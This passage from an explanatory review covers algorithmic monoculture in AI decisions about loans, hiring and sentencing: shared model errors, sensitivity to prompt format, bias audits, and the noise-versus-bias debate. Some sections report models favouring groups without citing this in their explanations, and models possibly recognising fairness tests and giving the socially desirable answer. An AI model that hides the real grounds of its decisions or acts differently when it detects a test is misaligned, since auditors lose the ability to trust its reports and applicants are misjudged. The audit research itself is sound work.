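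The test also treats models as the decision makers, but applicants deal with lenders. If eight of ten lenders buy the same popular model, most applicants benefit little from the variety among the other models on the market.

### Which models are in the comparison

An experiment by Jo and colleagues on the census income task shows how much the apparent similarity between models can depend on which other models are included in the analysis. All 57 models were conventional classifiers that they trained themselves: 40 random forests (which combine many decision trees), 15 small neural networks and two logistic regressions. When they analysed the forests alone, with a null model that accounts for difficulty, the forests' errors looked unrelated. Adding the logistic regressions, then the neural networks, and finally 25 artificial models that succeed at random made the forests look increasingly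 alike, although the forests' predictions had not changed.

Jo and colleagues trained only two logistic regressions because changing the settings of that method hardly changes its predictions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes a wider version of this problem. Many different models can be equally accurate, but standard training often fails to produce a diverse range of them. Developers who train their models the same way may all end up with similar ones from the Rashomon set.

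Language models would probably disagree more with conventional classifiers than with each other. Garnelo and Czarnecki tried to find a conventional method that reproduces a language model's predictions. On data with two columns, two simple kinds of method matched 91% to 92% of the predictions. On data with many columns, none of 252 versions of conventional methods matched more than 64.8%. But much of that gap may reflect the language model's poor accuracy on data with many columns, and models of very unequal accuracy would not be in the same Rashomon set.

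The same people may be refused even when models score them differently. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines decisions about a limited resource, which usually goes to the people with the lowest risk. Suppose a lender can make only three loans. If every model ranks the same three applicants highest, everyone else is refused whichever model the lender uses, even if the models score those applicants differently. Jain and colleagues give this practice of choosing the lowest-risk people as one reason why Rashomon sets have delivered less than their advocates promised. They also blame weak methods for finding varied models, and structural biases that lead every good model to rate some qualified people as risky.

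### Older and newer models

NeurIPS accepted the study of 50 models in September 2025, according to Gorecki's website, so the models it tested are older than that. Developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, and this progress has two opposing effects.

Better models make fewer mistakes, so there are fewer they can share. The proportion of good applicants whom every model refuses cannot exceed the proportion refused by the most lenient model. If one lender's model wrongly refuses 5% of good applicants, at most 5% are refused by every lender.

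Errors may also become more alike as accuracy rises, as Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found on exam questions. This could outweigh the drop in errors. If three models each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants and their errors are independent, 0.8% of those applicants are left without a loan. If each model wrongly refuses only 10%, but always the same people, 10% are left without one. It is unclear which effect is larger for current models on decisions about people.

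### One model, different answers

Some disagreement arises within a single model when the same information is presented differently. Zhang and colleagues sent each row in their comparison to the seven models several times, changing only how the request was written. In a dataset about blood donors, for example, the original version gave a person's record as an array of four numbers. The rewrites presented the same numbers as a list, as sentences, as a Markdown table or as a JSON object (a common format for exchanging data). Each of these format changes altered between 12% and 21% of every model's decisions. Shuffling or reversing the columns altered between 15% and 23%.

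Across six such rewrites of the table, each model changed between 32% and 43% of its decisions at least once. GPT-6 Luna changed the most, though some of its changes came from randomness in how it generates answers. For the models with public weights, repeating an identical request changed only 2% to 9% of decisions, so chance explains little of their sensitivity to the rewrites.

Models differed more in how they responded to changes in the question. Renaming or reordering the possible answers changed 2% to 8% of decisions for three of the four decision models, and 14% to 30% for the two ordinary language models with public weights. The fourth decision model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, changed 23% of its classifications when the order of the answers was reversed, nearly always to the answer now listed first. Two lenders using this model could disagree about an applicant because one lists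 "will repay" first and the other lists "will default" first. If every lender lists "will default" first, the model's preference for the first answer would make them agree on refusals that have no basis in the applicants' records.

Accuracy figures mostly don't show these changes. If a rewrite changes 20% of yes-or-no decisions about 1,000 applicants without affecting accuracy, 100 decisions go from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the average score on a measure that weights each class equally moved by less than one point for some models and by up to seven for others. The format affects which people a model gets wrong more than how many, which fits a result from Garnelo and Czarnecki, who ruled out the text format as the reason language models predict poorly from tables.

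The way data is presented can also affect overall accuracy, at least in older models. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Just Because You Can, Doesn't Mean You Should*, tested GPT-4o-mini on simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten numbers plus a little random variation. They gave the model ten solved examples, then changed the column names from the style of "X0" to the style of "First_Variable". This changed the average error by 82% with one distribution of the inputs and by 26% with another. Reversing the order of the examples changed it by 34% with the second distribution. After further training on 4,000 rows, the new names changed the error by about 2%, but switching to JSON changed it by 24%.

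Liu and colleagues found that randomness in the model's output could not explain these changes. Conventional methods are essentially unaffected. A linear regression, for example, gives the same predictions whatever its columns are called. TabPFN, a model built specifically for tables, still showed some sensitivity. Liu and colleagues also looked inside a Llama model for a possible cause and found that it put more weight on examples and variables near the start or end of the prompt than on those in the middle.

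The test data describe no real people, and GPT-4o-mini did the task badly to begin with. With ten examples, its average error was 0.92 on the second distribution, while linear regression trained on 4,000 rows had an error of 0.08. The variable names were also deliberately meaningless. In a real loan file, replacing "missed payments" with "X7" would remove information that a language model uses, so a different answer would be reasonable.

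Liu and colleagues measured changes in average error, which can hide changes in individual predictions. In one setting, shuffling the columns changed the average error by only 0.08%, but some predictions could have become worse while others improved. Counting changed decisions, as Zhang and colleagues did, comes closer to what an applicant would experience.

### Useful diversity or noise

Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that two lenders using the same model will often disagree on 15% to 23% of people if they list the columns in a different order. By comparison, two models that are each 80% accurate and make independent errors disagree on 32% of people. So even if every lender used the same model, some applicants would get different decisions from different lenders, as long as the lenders wrote their prompts differently.

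This variation could help some applicants, because a person refused by one lender might get a loan from the next, and fewer people would be refused by every lender. But the second decision is a poor second opinion, because it uses the same information and the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that the decisions that changed were mostly borderline cases, where the models were right about as often as they were wrong. Lenders therefore gain almost nothing from the variation, while borderline applicants get another chance at a loan that depends largely on luck.

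Rewriting the table may not help people whom the model confidently misjudges. Among the quarter of decisions in which Jev was most confident, only 0.9% changed under any rewrite. The figures were 1.4% for Clef and 3.1% for Kev-27B, two other decision models. If such a model is confident that a reliable borrower will default, changing the format will rarely help, and the borrower needs a lender with a different model or another source of information. Ordinary language models are less consistent. When Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by asking for the same decision ten times, about 20% of GPT-6 Luna's most confident decisions and 27% of Llama 3.3 70B's changed under some rewrite.

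The variation also harms the people subject to it. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) argues that choosing one good model over another often means choosing between similar people when there is no correct answer. It also points to research in which some demographic groups bore more of this arbitrariness than others. Ordinary fairness checks can miss such a difference. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 20% of good loan applicants in each of two groups. In the first group it always refuses the same people, while in the second the refusals shift among 40% of the group as the format changes. The error rates are equal, but the first group has more people who cannot get a loan anywhere, and the second has more people whose result depends on how someone arranged a table.

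Format also complicates comparisons between models. Suppose two models disagree about 20% of applicants, and each also changes 20% of its own decisions when the table's columns are shuffled. The disagreement between them may then not come from differences in how they were built, and a lender may get no more variety by adding the second model than by running the first one twice with the columns in a different order.

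## Bias that several models share

A lender can test a model for bias against women in two ways. The first, a counterfactual test, is to change only the sex on an application and see whether the decision changes. The second is to take past applicants who repaid their loans and compare the share of women the model would have refused with the share of men. If the shares are equal, the model satisfies what researchers call equality of opportunity.

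A model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, all of whom would repay, and 30 of the women and 10 of the men work part-time. A model that refuses all part-time workers passes the counterfactual test, because it ignores sex. But it wrongly refuses 30% of the women and only 10% of the men. The lender could equalize the error rates by having the model approve 20 of the part-time women. The model would then fail the counterfactual test, because it would refuse the same 20 applicants if their forms listed them as men.

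### The same group and the same people

Separately built models share a bias only if they put the same group at a disadvantage and the disadvantage falls on the same members of that group. Suppose three lenders' models each wrongly refuse 20% of the older applicants who would repay and 10% of the younger ones, so all three put older applicants at a disadvantage. If the models also wrongly refuse the same people, 20% of the older applicants who would repay and 10% of the younger ones cannot get a loan from any of the three lenders. If the models' errors are independent within each age group, those shares fall to 0.8% and 0.1%.

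Most audits report one gap per model, and these three models would produce the same gaps in both situations. Such audits can show that models favor the same groups, but not that they reject the same people. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a hiring study of ten models, is an exception because it also measures how often employers' models all reject the same candidate.

### Gaps in error rates

The early evidence came from a single model. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 rows from three standard datasets: Adult (incomes from the 1994 US census), German Credit, and the COMPAS records of defendants in Florida. Among people in Adult who earned more than $50,000, the model correctly identified women as earning that much 48 percentage points less often than men. The gap fell to 27 points when the researchers removed the sex column. Other columns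 still partly reveal a person's sex, since someone whose relationship is listed as "wife" is a woman. On COMPAS, removing the race column reduced the gap between African-American defendants and others from 33 points to 16.

On German Credit, GPT-3.5 classified almost everyone as a good risk, and its accuracy was about 50%. The gap between women and men was close to zero because a model that gives everyone the same answer always satisfies equality of opportunity.

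Even a model that makes the best possible use of the facts can have a gap in error rates. Suppose half of all men and a tenth of all women have a 60% chance of a high income, and everyone else has a 20% chance. A perfectly calibrated model with a threshold of 0.5 then correctly classifies 75% of the high-earning men but only 25% of the high-earning women. Real differences in income could therefore explain part of the gap in Adult, but probably not all of it, because random forests and small neural networks trained on the same data had much smaller gaps than GPT-3.5.

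Tests on more models have not shown bias in a consistent direction. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. On the US records, Gemma 2 9B favoured one sex by 11 points as a base model and the other by 13 points after post-training. Both gaps may be due to chance. The test sets had only about 120 to 290 rows, and a program that answered at random had gaps of 38 points on the German records and 35 on the US ones, larger than those of any of the ten models in the same comparison.

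*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) found that most of its models had a lower true positive rate for women than for men, while racial gaps were smaller. The paper suggests that the gender gap arose because the data included too few women, with sometimes more than four men for every woman. That could explain the large gap in the model trained on that data, but not the gaps in models that weren't trained on it.

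### Changing one detail

Counterfactual audits of hiring agree more often, at least about recent models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that models leave out when they explain a decision. They tested seven models on 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. A language model read 30 applications for each task and suggested details that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's sex, religion or writing style. It then wrote pairs of applications that differed in only one of these details. A detail counted as a hidden bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

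Arcuschin and colleagues added up the results across all three tasks for six of the models. All 22 gender biases favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minority applicants. The gaps in approval rates ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

The totals overstate how broadly the models agree, because they often count the same bias more than once under different wordings. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for four of the gender biases in hiring, which differ in whether the paired résumés varied by pronouns, first names or an explicit label. The 22 gender biases come from 12 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and the 21 racial or ethnic biases come from ten. The totals also exclude any bias that a model openly cited, so they would not include a model that marked women down and gave their sex as the reason.

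In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a simpler design with many more comparisons. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real entry-level jobs and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear preference. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women.

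An earlier field experiment with fictitious applications to large US firms found that employers favoured White names by 1.6 points. The later models therefore do not simply reproduce the employers' behaviour. However, GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023, so it is unclear whether it was typical of its generation.

Post-training is a likely common cause. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of the same models. Demographic details had little effect on the base versions but much more on the post-trained ones, which favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Arcuschin and colleagues had suggested that developers overcorrect when they train models to avoid harming disadvantaged groups, but had no direct evidence. The comparison supports part of that explanation. It also suggests that the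 training protects some groups and not others, perhaps because, as the paper argues, the training data represent them unequally. In *Monocultural Biases*, post-trained models were less likely than their base versions to hire older workers.

None of this establishes the second condition for shared bias. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same pairs, so they could easily have counted the pairs in which several models preferred the same candidate, but they report only totals for each model.

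### Decisions that change in both directions

Some audits count how many decisions change without recording who benefits. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models on short cases from ten fields, including lending, hiring and medicine. Swapping a name or another demographic detail changed 2.2% of decisions. Swapping a mark of authority, such as whether a study came from Harvard or a community college, changed 5.8%. Switching the framing, for example from "95% survived" to "5% died", changed 5.0%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that research on bias focuses too narrowly on demographics.

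Harmless edits, such as altering the punctuation or replacing a word with a synonym, also changed about 5% of decisions. The demographic result is therefore no evidence of bias, and the average for authority is barely above this noise. Authority had a clear effect in finance, where it changed 22.6% of decisions, and a smaller one in hiring (10.9%). But some marks of authority are relevant. One of the swaps tested was between a bank's leading analyst and an amateur's blog, and an investor has some reason to trust the analyst more.

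A model may change many decisions based on names yet show little overall bias. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 15% of pairs, the highest rate among the later models. It favored the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White name in about 1,460. These differences mostly cancel out, leaving a gap of three percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the 15% would greatly overestimate the model's bias against White candidates. But a candidate of either race could still lose an interview because of their name.

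### Lending and sentencing

The recent hiring audits find a small disadvantage for men and White candidates, but audits of lending also find disadvantages for other groups. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) compared financially identical versions of real US mortgage applications from White and minority census tracts (small statistical areas). Three of the four open models refused the minority-tract version significantly more often, by as much as 20.6 percentage points. Two of the four are versions of Llama, so the three include at least two separately built models. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

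The evidence on women and loans is mixed. Five of the seven models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested approved women slightly more often than men. But when Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, asked five models how much to lend a business owner, most recommended about $5,000 more for a man. The same model could approve more women but recommend smaller loans for them. Lerman and Dover's models also recommended about $2,000 to $14,000 more, depending on the model, for applicants described as Jewish. The effects of age, sex and religion varied in size, and sometimes in direction, between models. Human participants showed weaker effects, but there were only 1,000 of them across five scenarios, so the comparison could easily have missed small biases in people.

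In the loan task of Arcuschin and colleagues, both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured applicants with good English by two to five points, without citing this as a reason. English proficiency may be relevant to some jobs, but it has no obvious bearing on a loan once the model has the applicant's financial information. It may also be a proxy for national origin.

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of court decisions, used 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments to create 177,100 versions of case facts, changing details such as the defendant's sex or wealth or the judge's age. Sixteen models then proposed sentences. At the least random setting, 14 of the 15 models tested responded to more of these details than chance would explain. When the defendant's sex had a significant effect, the models generally gave women shorter sentences, and when household registration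 had a significant effect, they gave defendants registered in rural areas longer ones.

Both patterns match earlier research on human courts, so the models may have learned them from legal records. This complicates the explanation based on post-training. A model could favour women either by copying past decisions or by overcorrecting for them, and the fact that several models lean the same way does not show which is the cause.

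Hu and colleagues also measured whether models were less accurate for some groups than for others, which they show is different from bias. If a model gives men 100 months and women 200 months when the real sentence was 150 months for both, it is equally inaccurate for both sexes but strongly biased against women. The more accurate models also tended to be more biased. Since accuracy here means closeness to what human judges decided, a model could improve its score by reproducing the judges' biases. However, none of the models was very accurate, and the average error was more than five years.

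### How the audit affects the result

The way researchers indicate a person's group can change the result. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) ran the same cases with explicit demographic labels and with names, and most models showed less net bias with names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several cues, including names, dialect and explicit statements, and used the direction that most of them supported as the reference. An audit that used a single cue would have contradicted that direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Names seldom contradicted it, but dialect did in six of the nine comparisons on race.

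Rows in a lender's table usually do not include names, though they may include a postcode and the person's age or sex. The large hiring audits rely on names, so they are only weak evidence of how models treat such rows. The mortgage audit is more relevant because loan records often include location.

The direction of a bias can also depend on whether a model judges people one at a time or side by side. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated each request on its own from 1 to 5, Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants scored 0.05 to 0.09 points higher than White ones. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 positions lower than White ones, Hispanic claimants may have ranked lower too, and there was no effect for Black claimants.

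These effects are small. A difference of 0.067 positions amounts to losing one place in about 15 rankings. The reason for needing help had a much larger effect. When the models divided $10,000 among several people, people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choice had caused it.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests used 12 profiles from each field under 40 names, and the models rated candidates, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates at once. Of the 36 planned comparisons between groups, about two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. After Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for this,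 none of the comparisons was significant.

The yes-or-no result for hiring is the most informative of these. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that excludes gaps much larger than half a point. This is an average over five models, so opposite biases in individual models could partly cancel out. But it suggests that newer models respond less to names than some of those tested by Gao and colleagues. They found that OpenAI models favoured White names in 2023, favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no clear preference in 2026.

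The other results rule out bias less clearly. Black job candidates were still rated slightly higher, by 0.047 points, about half the advantage Lukk found. In lending and triage, the ranking test was too imprecise to detect a penalty as small as Lukk's. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran later added 12,000 ranked candidates, which was enough to rule out a penalty of that size. They also reran Lukk's original requests on their five models. The rating advantage and the ranking penalty were both in the same direction as before, but neither was statistically significant. The reversal may therefore depend on something in those requests, or may be too small to detect reliably.

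### Position and recognition

When a model compares candidates, their order in the prompt can affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in their rankings, although the difference between the two was within the margin of error. In an audit that always listed White candidates first, this advantage would look like racial bias. To avoid this problem, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) had 18 models judge each pair of résumés in both orders and averaged the results.

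Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a prompt contains four identical applications under names that suggest different races, its purpose is fairly obvious. Lukk found that the typical model always divided the money equally when the applications differed only in the race suggested by the name. When the applications also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between White and other applicants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious tests and given the socially desirable answer, although equal shares are also the right answer when people's needs are identical.

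Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate these explanations by adding candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models ranked them as ties every time, just as they did when only the names differed, so the equal treatment in these tests is not specific to race. When asked what the obvious tests were for, the models called them fairness or bias tests 89% of the time in their own words and 100% of the time when choosing from a list. But they recognised the hobby and neighbourhood tests just as often. The experiment can't show whether the models gave ties because they recognised a test or because the applications were otherwise the same.

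Asking models about a test can produce misleading results. When the applications differed in quality as well as name, only 2% of the models' own descriptions mentioned fairness, compared with 70% of the answers they chose from a list. For rankings that contained no demographic comparison, 74% of the answers chosen from the list mentioned fairness. An auditor who relied on the list would wrongly conclude that the test's disguise had failed.

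A flaw in the sample can also look like bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black candidates appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. But the two groups had different applications, and those under Black names were weaker. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording was only 0.01 points.

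## The case for consistent decisions

Several models may agree about an applicant because each has responded to the relevant facts and reached the right decision. In that case their agreement is a sign of quality, and disagreement is the thing that needs explaining. The argument for this view has four steps:

1. The relevant facts about a person settle what the right decision is.
2. The decision makers have excluded irrelevant factors, such as race or sex.
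3. If two of them reach different decisions on the same facts, at least one has made a mistake.
4. Agreement is therefore a merit.

If the facts settle a decision, any disagreement involves a mistake. As Collins writes in the blog post *Noise*, "Two inconsistent decisions cannot both be right." Excluding irrelevant factors matters because models could otherwise agree by sharing a prejudice.

Even so, we can infer less about models' error rates from their agreement than from their disagreement. If two models disagree about 30% of applicants, their average error rate is at least 15%, because one of them is wrong about each of those people. If they agree about everyone, their error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Even models that ignore race and sex can make the same mistake, such as giving too much weight to a recent change of address.

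The argument also rests on a moral principle, dating back to Aristotle, that like cases deserve like treatment. Two applicants with the same income and the same record should not get different answers because different people opened their files. But the principle needs a standard for which cases are alike, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have to specify that standard in each particular case. Johnson and Jordan (2025) formalized the principle in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike* and found that, contrary to what some critics had claimed, it is not empty, but it settles far more cases than most people would want, often in ways that most philosophers and lawyers would reject.

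Consistency can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a lender refuses a part-time worker who would have repaid, and an identical applicant arrives the next day. Treating like cases alike is a reason to refuse the second applicant too. In *Foolish Consistency*, a critique of following legal precedent, Peters argues that this kind of equality fails as a substantive norm for judges.

### Bias and noise

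*Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, makes the best-known modern case for consistency. Noise occurs when decisions on the same case differ and no relevant fact explains the difference. An excerpt published by Marketplace, *Wherever you look at human judgements, you are likely to find noise* (2021), describes US asylum cases that were assigned to judges at random, where one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%.

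Interviewed by Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman gave the formula behind the argument:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose an applicant has a true default risk of 0.20 and three loan officers estimate it at 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15. Their errors are 0.15, 0.05 and −0.05, so the bias is 0.05 and its square is 0.0025. The errors differ from the bias by 0.10, 0 and −0.10, so the squared noise is 0.0067. Squared bias and squared noise add up to 0.0092, which is the average of the three squared errors.

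Reducing noise therefore makes estimates more accurate on average, however large the bias is. An organisation can also measure its noise without knowing the right answers by giving the same case to several employees and comparing their judgments. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual difference was about 55%.

A UBS profile of Kahneman describes an experiment on criminal sentencing with 208 US federal judges. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by about four years on the same case. If the sentences followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 3.5 years. By the formula, that much noise adds as much to the squared error as making every sentence 3.5 years too long.

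Sunstein's lecture on the Blog of the APA, *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), describes research on bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. With the same information that judges had, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. Part of the gain comes from correcting a systematic mistake rather than from removing noise. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to the rest of the defendant's record.

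In *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), Sunstein argues that algorithms eliminate noise and so prevent unequal treatment. That is true of a fixed formula, but language models can change their decisions when someone only rearranges the table they are given. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports similar inconsistency when models judge texts. Informal wording changed about 12% of a Llama model's verdicts, while single changes of this kind changed only about 2% of a GPT model's. Newer and larger models tended to be more consistent.

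### Five lenders

The formula measures how far scores are from the truth, but whether an applicant gets a loan depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. Suppose five lenders approve anyone whose predicted risk is below 0.22. A sound applicant has a true risk of 0.20, but all five lenders share a bias that raises this applicant's score by 0.05. An unsound applicant has a true risk of 0.30, and the lenders score this person without bias. Each lender's scores also contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10.

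| | Sound applicant | Unsound applicant |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average score | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Chance of approval by one lender, with noise | 38% | 21% |
| Chance of at least one approval from five, with noise | 91% | 70% |
| Chance of any approval, without noise | 0% | 0% |

Each lender refuses the sound applicant with probability 0.62, so all five refuse with probability 0.62⁵, or about 9%. Without noise, every lender computes a score of 0.25 and refuses. Removing the noise cuts the mean squared error of the sound applicant's score by 80%, from 0.0125 to 0.0025, but it also removes any chance of a loan. Collins similarly argues that a biased bathroom scale, or any biased way of making decisions, is always wrong when it has little noise but may occasionally be right by luck when it is noisy.

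Noise is a poor safeguard, though, because it helps the unsound applicant too. Suppose a lender earns $2,200 on each repaid loan and loses $7,800 on each default, so it breaks even at a default risk of 0.22. On average, it then earns $200 on a loan to the sound applicant and loses $800 on a loan to the unsound one. With noise, the lender gains an average of $76 from each sound applicant (38% of $200) and loses about $170 from each unsound one (21% of $800). If equal numbers of each apply, the lender would do better to refuse them all.

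The best solution is to remove the bias as well as the noise. A lender with noise but no bias approves the sound applicant 58% of the time, and a lender with neither always does. Consistency is good for people whom the lenders score correctly. But if a shared bias puts people on the wrong side of the threshold, consistent lenders will all refuse them, which is the main objection to uniform decisions.

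### Whether the facts settle the decision

Even a perfect risk score leaves errors that no model could avoid. If an applicant's true risk is 0.20 and researchers compare the scores with the actual outcome (1 for default and 0 for repayment), the formula gains a third term:

expected squared error = bias² + noise² + p(1 − p),

where p is the true risk. For the sound applicant this is 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.1725. Removing all the bias and noise reduces it only to 0.16. As Sunstein's Blog of the APA lecture acknowledges, algorithms can outperform people across large populations without knowing what will happen in individual cases. A lender that refuses someone who would have repaid has not necessarily misjudged the risk.

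Two lenders can also agree about an applicant's risk and reasonably make different decisions, because each lender's threshold depends on what it would gain or lose from the loan. Employers' criteria differ even more, since one may need experience and another may prefer someone it can train. The argument for consistency therefore has to assume that decision makers share a goal as well as the facts.

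Some cases may have no single right answer, even for one decision maker. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models repeatedly on the same moral scenarios. The paper describes the scenarios on which a model's verdicts varied as open to several plausible judgments. Those verdicts were also more likely to change when the researchers altered the text, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49. Some inconsistency may therefore come from difficult cases rather than carelessness, although with correlations of this size, other causes could explain much of it.

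*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects to its definition of noise. Kahneman and his co-authors define noise as unwanted variation, which leaves open who decides what is unwanted. The review asks why lenient judges, rather than average ones, count as noisy.

The review also points out that discrimination can count as noise. Suppose two of five lenders score women 0.05 too high and the other three score them correctly. The average error is 0.02, so the squared bias is 0.0004, while the squared noise is 0.0006. By the formula, 60% of the squared error is noise, even though all of the error comes from the two lenders that treat women unfairly. If the other three lenders copied those two, the noise would disappear, but all five would score women 0.05 too high.

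### One institution or several

Kahneman's main examples concern decisions within a single organisation. He told UBS that it is unfair for a customer's premium to depend on which underwriter handles the file, because an organisation should speak with one voice. Two insurance companies that charge different premiums are not unfair in that way. He also told Nesterak that variety is valuable in many situations, such as among film reviewers or in teams whose members have different expertise.

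Lenders can each be consistent and still differ from one another. In the example above, suppose each lender always gives the sound applicant the same score, but the lenders' scores differ from one another by the same 0.10 as before. Nobody's result depends on the day or the employee, and the chance that at least one lender approves is still 91%. The argument against noise inside an organisation is therefore no reason for competing lenders to use the same model.

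The case for consistency applies more widely where people cannot go elsewhere. A defendant receives one sentence from one court system, and a person claiming a public benefit usually deals with one agency. Variation between judges or caseworkers doesn't give these people a second chance, and it makes their result depend on who gets the file. A public agency therefore has a stronger reason to make uniform decisions than competing private lenders do, but a bias in its model is also more serious because people have no other agency to try.

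### Three ways to exclude a factor

The claim that decision makers have excluded irrelevant factors can mean at least three things. A lender may hide a factor by deleting it from the form. It may ensure that its decisions always pass a counterfactual test, meaning that changing only that factor never changes the decision. Or it may remove the factor's influence through other features.

A lending model is invariant to the date-of-birth field if the lender deletes that field, or if the model receives it but doesn't use it. Either way, the model can still penalise short credit histories, which almost everyone aged 22 has.

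Credit history is a proxy for age in this example because it is a permitted feature that carries information about a forbidden one. Features that reveal little individually may also act as a proxy in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example.

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, argues that average measures of how much a feature reveals, such as correlation, can miss a proxy. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants are women, and ten of the women and none of the men list a women's college. The correlation between listing the college and being a woman is 0.10, but the college reveals the sex of everyone who lists it.

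Sharma instead looks for the value or range of a feature where members of a group are most concentrated. The feature counts as a proxy if their share there reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence that the lender chooses to require. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of applicants and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would make proxies for small groups much harder to detect, because the smaller group would need evidence about 32 times as strong.

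The test identifies features that carry information about a group, but someone still has to judge which of these proxies are relevant enough for a lender to keep using. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, as Sharma notes, yet the industry accepts them because they help to predict repayment. People who agree that race should not matter may disagree about postcodes. Checking for proxies also requires data on the protected attribute. A lender that never records race has to estimate it, usually from names and addresses, and the estimates can make a proxy look weaker than it is.

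Written applications are even harder to anonymise. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) examines German résumés written by language models and finds that grammar and word choice can reveal gender after anonymisation. For example, a female teacher is a "Lehrerin" rather than a "Lehrer", the masculine form.

Some researchers try to remove the information inside the model instead. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) proposes a way to do this for written profiles without knowing which group each person belongs to. The paper tests the method using display names and countries as stand-ins for identity, and warns that a smaller gap on this test does not guarantee fairness elsewhere.

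### What masking achieves

Hiding a field can reduce bias without eliminating it. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 language models to choose one person from each of a series of pairs. In 12 situations the person chosen would benefit, for example by getting a mortgage or a promotion. Each pair was a man and a woman with different documents, and each model judged the pair again with the genders swapped, so the quality of the documents could not favour either sex overall.

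The models chose the woman in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions. When Rozado deleted the gender field but kept the names, the figure fell to 54.1%. Deleting the field therefore removed only about a third of the models' preference for women. Rozado suggests that first names account for the rest, which is plausible, but the study did not include a version without names.

Removing the explicit field worked better for ethnicity than for sex. The models chose White candidates slightly less often than others when the ethnicity field was present, but at roughly equal rates when it was removed, even though the names remained. This may be because first names usually indicate sex more clearly than names indicate ethnicity, but the original ethnicity effect was so small that little of it could have remained even if the names had indicated ethnicity clearly.

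In 12 other situations, such as layoffs and evictions, being chosen was bad for the person. The models chose the man 51.3% of the time in these situations, which is close to even. A lender that tested a model only on approvals could therefore be misled about how the same model would choose which customers to pursue for late payments.

The order of the candidates mattered slightly more than their gender. When being chosen was good, the models picked the first person listed 57.2% of the time. Masking cannot remove this effect, since one person has to be listed first.

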